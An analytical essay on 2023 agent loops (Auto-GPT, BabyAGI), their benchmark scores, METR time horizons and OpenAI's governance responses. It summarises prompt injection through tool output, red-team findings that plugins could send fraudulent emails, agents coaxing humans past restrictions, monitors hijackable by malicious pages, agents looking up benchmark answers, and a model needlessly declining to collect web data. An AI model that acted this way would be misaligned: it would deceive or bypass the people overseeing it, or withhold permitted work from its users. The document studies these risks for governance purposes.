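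Mialon and colleagues called Auto-GPT's results "disappointing" for Level 2 and even for Level 1, compared with GPT-4 without plugins, but in their own figures Auto-GPT scored higher on Level 1. They suggested that the way the program prompted GPT-4 might be the cause and wanted a new evaluation. They ran GPT-4 alone three times but gave no spread for Auto-GPT, which suggests they ran it only once. Auto-GPT answered 21 of 146 Level 1 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 20%, so its gain on that level could also be chance.

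A later set of figures probably isn't independent confirmation. In *Eliza*, a paper about their own agent software for cryptocurrency applications, Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025) listed Auto-GPT at 15.05%, 0.63% and 0% on the three levels, and GPT-4 at 9.68%, 1.89% and 0%. They did not explain where these baselines came from. The percentages fit totals of 15 correct answers for Auto-GPT and 12 for GPT-4 on the 300 GAIA questions whose answers Mialon's team had kept private for a public leaderboard. If the figures do come from those questions, they cover part of the same benchmark, and Auto-GPT answered three more questions correctly than GPT-4.

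BabyAGI doesn't seem to have a published score on any of these tests. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (September 2023) describes the program but doesn't test it. Nakajima's original script would have been hard to test because it couldn't open a web page or click on a product.

### Changing the model and adding the loop

The ALFWorld study kept the loop the same and changed the model. Auto-GPT won 10 games with GPT-3.5, 11 with Claude and 65 with GPT-4. Vicuna could not produce replies in the required format, so it scored zero. GAIA did the opposite, testing GPT-4 with and without Auto-GPT's loop, and the total score hardly changed.

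The simplest explanation is that when Auto-GPT did a task well, it was mostly because GPT-4 could already do the parts of that task. Auto-GPT's loop let GPT-4 take actions and gave it a record of earlier steps, but did little to improve its reasoning or planning.

This comparison combines two different benchmarks, which is a weakness. ALFWorld can't show what the loop added, because a model has to be in some kind of loop to play the game. GAIA tests memory as well as action, so GPT-4 alone had a chance at some of the questions. A better experiment would test several models on the same tasks, both without a loop and with several different loops.

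Two other studies come closer to this and show that the choice of scaffold can matter a great deal. In May 2023, Wang, Xie and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. They also rebuilt Auto-GPT for the game with the same model. In a new world, each agent had three attempts at making each of four items, such as a compass and a diamond pickaxe. Auto-GPT failed all 12 attempts, and Voyager succeeded in all 12.

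Voyager wrote small programs for skills, tested them, and saved the working ones in a library for reuse. When Wang and colleagues gave Auto-GPT this library, it succeeded in 4 of the 12 attempts. Voyager without its library still succeeded in 11, so most of its advantage must have come from other parts of the scaffold.

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap in machine-learning work. An agent succeeded if it improved a program's performance by at least 10% over the starting version. With GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate was 2.9% in Auto-GPT's loop and 26.0% in the paper's own agent. With Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, the rates were 13.5% and 37.5%. Changing either the model or the scaffold made a large difference to the success rate.

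Each team had designed the scaffold that beat Auto-GPT, and had adapted Auto-GPT to a job it wasn't written for. Wang and colleagues said that no existing agent worked in Minecraft without changes. Both teams' results may therefore understate what a careful Auto-GPT user could have achieved. But the gaps are very large, and poor adaptation seems unlikely to explain all of them.

A better scaffold doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues added an imitation model's suggestion to each prompt and told the model to treat it only as a reference. In the household games, GPT-4's wins rose from 65 to 69, but GPT-3.5's fell from 10 to 4 because it tended to follow bad suggestions and repeat them. Some scaffolds may be nearly interchangeable for a given model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% on GAIA's public questions in one scaffold and 49.7% in another.

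GPT-4 seems to have had most of the competence, and Auto-GPT's loop used it badly. That is partly good news for people who test models, because they can sensibly look for dangerous abilities in the model itself. But they would have to test it in the best scaffold they can find. Someone who had seen only Auto-GPT's Minecraft attempts would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 couldn't make a compass.

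### Harmless tasks and dangerous ones

These benchmarks add to the evidence against the non-agency claim, since the models chose one action after another towards a goal in hundreds of tasks. They don't test the refusal claim, because all the tasks were harmless.

For the same reason, they are poor evidence for the incapacity claim. WebShop ran on an isolated server with no real sellers. GAIA required no action on a website beyond clicking, and Mialon and colleagues deliberately left out posting comments, uploading files and making bookings. Neither benchmark tested whether an agent could deceive someone, break into a computer or copy itself, so ARC's agent tests are more relevant to that claim despite their small size.

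Auto-GPT couldn't reliably buy the right hair towel, which is some evidence that it wasn't much of a threat. A plan to take over servers also requires an agent to keep track of its progress, and Auto-GPT was bad at that. But an average score on errands is only a rough guide to how an agent will do on other tasks. GPT-4 with specialist chemistry tools had already found purchasable alternatives to a compound, a task that most people who could pass GAIA would find difficult.

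Failure also matters more in some uses than in others. A shopper will stop using a program that gets the right item 12 times out of 50, but a fraudster who sends 50 messages and gets 12 replies may consider that a success. An average benchmark score is useful for judging a shopping assistant. For misuse risk, it matters more whether the agent ever succeeds and how cheaply someone can try again.

WebShop measures one small kind of harm, spending money on the wrong thing. Auto-GPT made 22 wrong purchases with GPT-4, 37 with GPT-3.5 and 41 with Claude. The two weaker models were less safe in this respect because they bought something almost every time, whereas GPT-4 more often ended a run without buying.

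## Why the loops failed in 2023 and why the same design later worked

Auto-GPT bought the wrong product more often than the right one, although GPT-4 could handle most of the individual steps in such a job. It usually produced something sensible when asked for a web search, a short file or a draft email. The failures came from chaining dozens of these steps together, with each prompt made up largely of the model's earlier output.

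Most people had given up on both programs by the end of 2023, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls in *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (Understanding AI, 2025). In the second half of 2024, developers began to offer coding and research agents that could finish long jobs fairly consistently. These agents still called a model in a loop, but the models were much better.

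### How a run went off course

In the dinner-for-six example, the model might leave the nut allergy out of its summary of the guest list. The program saves the summary and includes it in the next prompt as fact. The recipe search, shopping list and order can then all be reasonable and still produce a lasagne that one guest can't eat. A later step would have to reopen the original file to catch the mistake, and nothing in the prompt indicates a need to.

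The small context window made this worse. GPT-4's standard window held about 8,000 tokens. If the standing instructions take up 1,000 tokens and every turn adds 500, the window is full after 14 turns, and the program has to cut something. A memory search could bring older text back, but it looks for the most similar text, which isn't always what the model needs. When the model is choosing a dessert in turn 30, a search for "dessert for six" will probably return more recipes and miss the line about nuts.

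A failed command produces an error message, which goes into the next prompt and gives the model something to respond to, but an invented temperature or user test produces no error. Neither program could reliably check whether a step had achieved anything, and for many jobs such a check is hard to write. For example, a short script can confirm that a tutorial file exists, but not that the tutorial puts the Start button in the right corner.

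The agents also repeated themselves because nearly identical prompts lead to nearly identical replies when the model's output has little randomness. A search that finds nothing useful barely changes the next prompt, so the model may well output the same search again. BabyAGI had a similar problem. An early reviewer quoted by Lee complained that it "kept changing task number one instead of moving on to task number two".

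In April 2023 Mowshowitz passed on a user's advice to watch Auto-GPT in case it got caught in a loop, and commented, "That's easy enough to fix". He was half right, because a few lines of code can detect that a program has run the same command three times, but the model still has to come up with a better command.

### The arithmetic of fifty steps

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that a single failure ruins the job. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then

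$$p^{\,n}$$

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Steps before the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | about 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | about 693 |

The difference between a 95% and a 99% success rate per step is hard to notice over a few steps. Over fifty steps, a program with the lower rate nearly always fails, while one with the higher rate succeeds more often than not.

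The formula leaves out recovery, which is a serious omission. If the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, its effective reliability per step is

$$p + (1-p)\,r$$

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and can't repair its mistakes has an 8% chance of finishing fifty steps. If it makes mistakes at the same rate but repairs four out of five of them, its effective reliability rises to 99% per step and its chance of finishing rises to 61%, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take.

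Failures also depend on the task, so they aren't independent from one attempt to the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent on software tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Trying again will help with the tasks that have mixed results, but probably not with those the agent always fails.

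### Learning from examples without mistakes

Lee attributes the drift to how companies trained the models, and begins with an earlier example. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded himself playing the racing game SuperTuxKart and trained a neural network to predict which buttons he would press. The network drove well for a few seconds, then drifted to the side and fell off the track. Ross was a good player who mostly stayed in the middle of the road, so his recordings contained few examples of how to get back there.

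Ross and his adviser, Drew Bagnell, described this problem of compounding errors in a 2011 paper. A small mistake puts the system in a situation that its training examples rarely cover, which makes another mistake more likely. In an extreme case, the first mistake has probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and every step after it is wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps in a run of $T$ steps is

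$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right)\approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

where the approximation holds while $\varepsilon T$ is small. With a 1% chance of a first mistake, a 50-step run has about 11 wrong steps on average, and a 100-step run about 37. Independent mistakes would give averages of a half and one.

Ross fixed this by letting the network drive while he pressed the buttons he would have pressed in its place. He retrained it on these corrections before each new lap. This gave the network examples of recovery, and it stayed on the track after only a few laps.

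A language model's initial training on documents people wrote is also a form of imitation. Few of those documents show a program making a bad web search in step 12 and fixing the damage in step 13. Lee thinks BabyAGI and AutoGPT drifted for much the same reason as Ross's car, because a longer task takes more tokens and gives small mistakes more chances to grow. He sees the same problem in the Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and declared its love for a New York Times reporter during a conversation of more than two hours. Microsoft responded by limiting chats to five rounds.

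AI companies turned to reinforcement learning because nobody could correct every mistake a language model might make, the way Ross had corrected his car's. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem, its attempt is scored automatically, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Maths and programming suit this method because software can check the answers. Companies spent a growing share of their training budgets on such methods during 2024. That September, OpenAI released o1, which could generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answered.

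GPT-4 complicates this explanation because OpenAI had already trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. But in the method Lee describes, human raters choose the better of two responses. This training rewards good replies to a message and gives the model little practice at recovering when a long task starts to go wrong.

Lee also cites a 2025 study in which researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities trained models on the same problems by imitation and by reinforcement learning. With more imitation training, the models got worse at unfamiliar problems. With reinforcement learning, they did almost as well on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones. The results support the general idea, though they can't show what went wrong inside Auto-GPT.

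The software company StackBlitz provides more direct evidence because it attempted a similar product twice within a year, though the account is one executive's recollection. The company tried to build a product that writes whole apps in early 2024, but its chief executive, Eric Simons, said the available models couldn't write accurate enough code. When it tested a new generation of models in mid-2024, it found that they could, and the product became Bolt.new.

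### Mistakes and repairs in 2025

If Lee is right, agents built on models that predate this change in training should still get stuck as Auto-GPT did, while agents built on newer models should make mistakes but recover from more of them. Two studies from 2025 broadly fit this pattern, although neither was designed to test it.

Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, tested three open-source agent programs on 34 tasks, such as extracting data from websites and analysing tables. Each program ran with mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. In the logs, the researchers found agents endlessly repeating the same failed sub-task, losing parts of the conversation when a large web page filled the context window, and planning steps that the program had no means of carrying out.

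In one run, a stray space in a column name caused an error. The agent tried to fetch the whole row instead, got an empty table, and kept failing until it reached its limit. In the program whose success rate was plotted by round, the rate rose quickly between the third and tenth rounds and hardly at all after that. More rounds gave the agents some chance to recover from errors, but an agent that hadn't recovered by the tenth seldom did.

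The smaller model succeeded in 54 of its 102 runs and GPT-4o in 46. The gap could be due to chance, but Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes made a valid plan and then stopped, either to ask for needless confirmation or to decline to collect data from websites.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested mostly newer models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour. On two of the three benchmarks in this analysis, almost every run had at least one failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded at the task. Runs in which the agent repaired a mistake were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Agents that checked their results, for instance by writing tests for their code, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed.

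Some of this is correlation, since an easy task is also easier to check and repair. But the failed tool calls show that one failure doesn't necessarily ruin a job. The same team found that more reasoning effort brought no improvement in 21 of 36 comparisons, so it isn't a reliable fix. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, which has little to do with the model's training.

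### GAIA two years later

Auto-GPT with GPT-4 answered fewer than 5% of the GAIA questions correctly in 2023, and none at the hardest level. The leaderboard page *GAIA Benchmark* shows that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, answered 107 of the 165 public questions correctly (64.85%) in a single run with high reasoning effort. It scored 42% at the hardest level.

A later model did better still, but only in one of its two scaffolds. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* shows 74.55% in a general-purpose scaffold and 30.91% in one designed for web research, which cost more than twice as much to run. The scaffold clearly still mattered with a good model, but even the lower score was more than six times Auto-GPT's, so a poor scaffold no longer brought results back to 2023 levels.

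The answers to these 165 questions are public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. Agents can also look answers up, and the leaderboard's researchers caught some doing so in eight cases on another benchmark. The 300 questions with private answers are a more reliable test. By April 2026, Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, listed a top score of 92.36% on these, about the same as the human score of 92%. The leading systems combined models from several companies, so their scores don't measure any single model's ability.

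### From minutes to hours

METR has a longer series of measurements that includes the original GPT-4. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. METR then fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the human time $t$:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln t)}}, \qquad t_{50}=e^{a/b}$$

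The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from the agent's results, and $t_{50}$ is its 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The agent usually needs much less time.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
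| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours |

The values down to Claude Opus 4.5 are those METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so later editions differ somewhat. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of about 270, or eight doublings in three years.

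The table also helps separate the effect of the model from that of the loop. METR ran GPT-4 in its own software, which was more carefully designed than Auto-GPT, with a context window of about 32,000 tokens, four times the standard size. The horizon was still only a few minutes, so neither Richards's code nor the small window can have been the whole problem. For newer models METR chooses among several scaffolds, one of which is still ReAct. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, which fits the arithmetic of recovery, along with better reasoning and tool use.

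But it is easy to read too much into the horizon. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows the code. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

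The early growth may also look more impressive than it was. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks that took people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

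In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did less well on work that calls for judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

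*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own office tasks and that none met its standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that agents inside those companies handle much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. The loop now works in the sense that it often finishes well-specified jobs that take hours, which Auto-GPT almost never did, but it isn't yet as dependable as a good colleague.

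### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, is a later relative of Auto-GPT. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats OpenClaw as the model for a generation of systems. It describes earlier agents as highly fragile, because a badly formatted action, a failed tool call or an uncorrected error could derail an entire run.

An OpenClaw-style system still has a model choose an action, carries it out and feeds the result back. Most of the additions address weaknesses of the 2023 programs:

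| Need | Auto-GPT or BabyAGI in 2023 | OpenClaw-style systems |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of earlier work | Similarity search over saved text | A lasting workspace with files and logs |
| Checking results | Mostly the model's own report | Procedures that inspect the final state of the workspace |
| Recovering from errors | An error message in the next prompt | Progress monitoring, and recovery steps written into reusable "skills" |
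| Limiting actions | The user's key press, unless switched off | Permissions attached to the workspace |

A skill here is a stored procedure for a type of task that specifies the order in which to use tools and the checks to run. Voyager had a library of skills in 2023, and Auto-GPT had a workspace folder, so the individual ideas aren't new. They are more useful with a model that responds sensibly when a check fails.

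The table describes how Zhang and colleagues characterise the design and doesn't measure how often it succeeds. They still count accumulating errors and dependence on the context window among the main weaknesses of current systems. They also warn that safety gets harder when a model's outputs are actions with side effects. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a small example from simulated flight bookings, where some agents paid with the wrong credit card.

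### How long an incapacity claim lasts

The claim in April 2023 that Auto-GPT was too weak to be dangerous was probably right about that program with the models it could call then. But Auto-GPT and BabyAGI both called existing models, so anyone could improve them by changing the model name in the settings. The weakness was mostly in the models, and the models' developers were working hard to remove it.

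If reliability per step rose from 95% to 99% between two model releases, the claim that an agent cannot complete a harmful task of fifty steps could go from roughly true to false, even with no change to the scaffold.

METR's trends give a rough idea of how quickly such a claim goes out of date. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, which is growth by a factor of 3.6 in a year. At the 89-day doubling time it measured from 2024 on, the factor is about 17. These figures are for software tasks, and a dangerous ability could improve more slowly or more quickly. Even so, a year-old failure on a dangerous task is poor evidence about this year's model, so developers have to repeat the test with each new one.

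Repeating the measurement has become harder. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, and in 2026 METR's tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measured horizon. Showing that a model can't do something requires tasks it fails, and METR had already acknowledged in January 2026 that its suite contained relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do.

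## How OpenAI and the two projects responded

OpenAI announced a way to connect ChatGPT to other software a week before Richards released Auto-GPT. During the rest of 2023, the company added several of the amateur scaffolds' functions to its products, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, kept calling the model a tool.

### From plugins to assistants

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, published on 23 March 2023, clearly states the technical premise behind the tool argument. OpenAI wrote that a language model by itself can only "emit text", and that "you need another process" to follow instructions in that text. Tallinn had called this process a "master program" in 2011. In OpenAI's version, a company such as the grocery service Instacart described its service in a file, ChatGPT's prompt included the description, and the model could then call the service. OpenAI promised "safe, constrained actions"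 in response to a user's explicit request.

Red teamers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and carry out sophisticated prompt injection. OpenAI therefore limited the two plugins it ran itself. The web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, which ruled out most purchases. The Python interpreter ran in a sealed environment with no internet access. OpenAI also at first gave only a small group of users access to plugins.

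These limits applied only to OpenAI's own scaffold. Anyone who wanted GPT-4 to write a Python script and run it with internet access could soon use Auto-GPT.

On 13 June, OpenAI released function calling, which replaced one of the clumsiest parts of Auto-GPT. Richards's program had to use a long prompt to get a command from the model and then repair the JSON. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to produce such commands. A developer describes a function, such as one that sends an email, and the model decides whether to call it and supplies the recipient and text. Willison (2023) explained the same day that the developer's code still runs the function and returns the result to the model.

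A separate program still carried out the actions, but OpenAI was now training the model to choose them in a format that a program could execute. After June, an Auto-GPT-style loop was harder to describe as an odd use of a chat model.

OpenAI acknowledged an exploit in which text returned by a tool instructed the model to do something the user hadn't intended. It advised developers to rely on trusted tools and to ask the user before sending an email, posting online or buying anything. Auto-GPT already asked for confirmation by default. But developers didn't have to follow the advice, and OpenAI had little chance of seeing whether their code included the confirmation step.

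The June update also changed other people's loops, because programs that requested the model by the plain name "gpt-4" were due to switch to the new version automatically on 27 June. OpenAI warned that a new version could be worse at some tasks even if it was better at most.

In November, OpenAI began providing more of the scaffold itself. Its *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) presented the Assistants API as a first step towards "agent-like experiences" in developers' own applications. OpenAI would store the conversation, handle the limits of the context window, search the developer's documents and run Python in a sandbox. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI had needed their own code for memory, and Auto-GPT ran its scripts on the user's machine.

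In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo, with a context window of 128,000 tokens and lower prices. Fifty steps, each with 4,000 tokens of prompt and 300 of reply, would have cost $6.90 with GPT-4 in the spring and $2.45 at the new prices.

OpenAI said developers could use this approach to build applications that "have goals". This is consistent with the model having no goals of its own, since the developer or user supplies them. But it is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that products built from the model also lack goals because the model does.

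### "A tool, not a creature"

Altman's best-known statement on the subject comes from a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, about six weeks after Auto-GPT's release. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was.

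In an answer about jobs, Altman said it was important to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and that people have "a great deal of control" over how they use it. He then said GPT-4 was good at tasks, not jobs.

In that context, Altman's remark was mainly about who is in charge, and it described ChatGPT fairly. It fits Auto-GPT less well. A user who approves each command keeps a good deal of control, but one who switches on continuous mode chooses to give up most of it at the start. Altman didn't discuss this case, so his answer is weak evidence of what he thought about loops.

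Altman also told lawmakers at a dinner that AI was a tool and not a "creature", according to Representative Ro Khanna (CNN, 2023). After the hearing, a reporter asked how soon AI might become self-aware. Altman replied that it was important to keep saying "tool" because "it's so tempting to anthropomorphize it", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*. The reason he gave concerns consciousness more than autonomy, so a program can run for hours without supervision and still not be a creature in this sense.

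Altman also told the senators at the hearing that GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests than any comparable model in wide use. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what counted as harmful, he listed violent content, content encouraging self-harm, and adult content. He was asked to keep the answer short, and his examples covered only things a model might write. He did not mention actions that a program might take on the model's instructions, such as deleting a file or emailing a stranger.

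Elsewhere in the hearing, he described a safeguard outside the model. Asked about election misinformation, he said that OpenAI also monitored use and could detect someone generating a lot of false tweets, even if one such tweet would be acceptable. Monitoring of this kind can detect a pattern across requests, which a refusal can't do. He also worried that as models improved, users would apply less and less of their own judgement to the answers, and Karnofsky's case for tools relied on that judgement.

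Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, raised Auto-GPT twice. "Auto-GPT frightens me," he told Hirono, because it gave a model access to the internet and to source code. He said ChatGPT plugins had led somebody to build it a few weeks later. That link is doubtful, because Auto-GPT came out only a week after OpenAI announced plugins, had its own commands and called OpenAI's API directly. His security concern doesn't depend on that link. Both times, the next senator to speak didn't ask Altman about the program.

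The witnesses' proposals for regulation would have treated Auto-GPT quite differently:

- **Altman** wanted an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with tests such as whether a model can replicate itself. Richards had trained no model, so a licence of this kind would probably have applied to OpenAI and not to him.
- **Marcus** wanted outside reviewers to be satisfied about cybersecurity before anyone released a product like Auto-GPT, which would have covered Richards directly.
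- **Christina Montgomery** of IBM, who also called AI "just a tool", wanted rules for particular uses. Under her approach, a loop that writes song lists and a loop that trades shares could face different rules even if they run the same code.

### What OpenAI said about the loops themselves

OpenAI's product announcements from June and November 2023 neither mention Auto-GPT or BabyAGI nor restrict programs of that kind. OpenAI could still have commented on them or acted against them, for example by suspending individual accounts under its usage policies without announcing it.

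In early April, Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher then at OpenAI, called "AutoGPTs" the next frontier of prompt engineering. He was more cautious in May, when he gave a talk called *State of GPT* at a Microsoft conference. He described Auto-GPT as a source of inspiration but advised against using it in practical applications because it didn't yet work very well.

Karpathy could consistently believe that the idea was promising and that the program wasn't ready. His advice matched what reviewers had found, but it was about reliability and didn't address safety. Neither remark stated company policy.

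### The cheesecake and the plane ticket

In December 2023 OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. They defined agency as the degree to which a system can adapt while achieving complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision, and saw no clear line between "agents" and systems like GPT-4. The paper doesn't name Auto-GPT or BabyAGI, but most of its advice applies to them.

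Their main example is a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Several people could have prevented this:

- The *model developer*, who trains the model, could have made it more reliable.
- The *system deployer*, who builds and operates the system around the model, could have required approval for purchases.
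- The *user* could have declined to let an unreliable program spend money.
- The airline could have insisted on confirmation by a person.

Each party can blame the others after an accident, so Shavit and colleagues wanted agreed standards of good practice for each role, which would let people ask who had fallen short. They also wanted at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

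They acknowledged that a model's developer could not yet guarantee to deployers and users how the model would behave, and might never have intended it for a particular agent. They left open how much responsibility the developer had in that case, which was roughly OpenAI's position with Auto-GPT.

Several of their warnings describe problems that Auto-GPT's users had already encountered. A person who has to approve many actions in a short time gives each one less thought, and the approval may become a "rubber stamp". The reasoning a model displays may not be what produced its output. An agent can also get around a fixed restriction by persuading a person to do the forbidden thing for it. Shavit and colleagues suggested making agents stop periodically until someone reauthorises them, which is nearly the opposite of a mode that runs forever.

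They also discussed using a second AI system to monitor the first, much like the "safety agent" proposed for BabyAGI. Using the same model for both jobs could double the running cost, and a malicious web page that hijacks the agent might hijack the monitor as well. They thought the idea deserved more research but called its value uncertain. They wrote that even all of their practices together would not be enough for the AI systems of the day.

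### Tests with the tools supplied

The paper is also relevant to testing claims that a system cannot do something. Shavit and colleagues described a company that built a troubleshooting agent on GPT-4 and tested its information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. They pointed out that an agent can pass such tests and still fail to chain the steps together. They knew of few better methods than testing the whole agent in conditions close to real use.

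Meanwhile, OpenAI was making its own testing more formal. On 18 December 2023 it introduced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which sets out how the company tracks, evaluates, forecasts and protects against catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI wrote in it that the scientific study of these risks had "fallen far short" of what was needed.

The 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* reports a replication result more usefully than the GPT-4 system card did. GPT-4o, when given tools, scored 0% on autonomous replication tasks over 100 trials. The earlier card reported only that GPT-4 was "ineffective".

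A score of zero still leaves some room. If every trial had the same chance of success $p$, the largest value that 100 straight failures would leave plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 3\%$$

At a 3% success rate, someone who could make another hundred attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The real trials covered different tasks, so this is only a rough bound. A larger uncertainty is that the result applies only to the tools OpenAI supplied, and an outside programmer might supply better ones.

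OpenAI has since extended its public safety commitments beyond test results and its models' answers to include company procedures and model security. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, describes how the company assesses and reduces "systemic risks" and protects its models' cybersecurity.

Model security matters for loops in particular. In 2023 a GPT-4 loop had to send its prompts to the company hosting the model, usually OpenAI, which could monitor them and cut off the user. A thief with a copy of the model could run it in a loop without either check. The framework is still organized around the model, since it concerns models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI wrote that it would keep using the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

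### Auto-GPT as a company

Early on, Richards and his contributors disclaimed responsibility in Auto-GPT's README. They offered the program as an experiment, "as-is" and without any warranty, and accepted no liability for losses. Users took on all the risks, including the bill from OpenAI. Disclaimers like this are common in open-source software, where volunteers give code away without knowing who will run it. Unlike most open-source programs, though, Auto-GPT also came with a warning that it might do things its user would never authorise.

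Richards soon turned AutoGPT, until then a volunteer effort, into a company, which raised 12 million dollars from investors in October 2023. The team also built a template for writing new agents and a benchmark that developers could use to check whether a change had made their agent better or worse. The benchmark was a sensible response to the spring's reviews, because it is hard to tell from popular demonstrations whether a project is improving.

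By 2024 AutoGPT had become mainly a platform for building and running agents. Users connect blocks, each of which performs one action, into a workflow. They therefore decide much of the order in advance, whereas in the 2023 program, which survives separately as AutoGPT Classic, the model chose each next command. Nakajima had made a similar change with BabyCatAGI.

The platform also changed the company's role. A programmer who posts code on GitHub builds a system but doesn't run it. A company that hosts agents for its customers does both, so it can set limits, watch for trouble and switch an agent off. Such a company would find it harder to argue that the user is responsible for everything.

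### Who answers for the ticket

Suppose a user had added a payment plugin to Auto-GPT in 2023, asked for cheesecake supplies and typed "y -20", and the program had bought the ticket to Japan at step 17. Where each party drew the system boundary affects who would answer for it:

| Source of the boundary | What it includes | Who would answer for the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's refusal figures | The model and one prompt | Nobody, since buying groceries is a harmless request |
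| OpenAI's advice of June 2023 | The model and the developer's code | The developer, if the program didn't ask before buying |
| Auto-GPT's README | The program, offered as an experiment | The user |
| Shavit and colleagues | The model, the scaffold, the user and the businesses they deal with | Whoever fell short of agreed good practice |

Altman's position at the hearing was closest to the last row. When Senator Dick Durbin asked him about legal liability, he answered that companies like OpenAI bear "a lot of responsibility" for their tools, but that users and the people who build products in between do too. According to the U.S. Senate record, he didn't yet know how the law should divide that responsibility. Taken alone, his remark about a tool under people's control suggests a simpler division than the one he described a few minutes later.

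The users left few statements about responsibility, but they seem to have treated the program as something separate from the person running it. Browder credited Auto-GPT with saving him money, Piltch complained that it never asked for details, and ChaosGPT's user had the program tweet in its own name. Meanwhile, the program's developers were telling users that they were responsible for whatever it did.

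The roles that Shavit and colleagues define also fit a downloaded program awkwardly. They define the system deployer as the party that builds and operates the system. Richards and the volunteers built Auto-GPT, but each user operated it on their own computer, with their own OpenAI account and settings. The user therefore did part of the deployer's job, often without the knowledge it required. Shavit and colleagues allow that several parties could share a role but don't try to settle how they should divide its duties.

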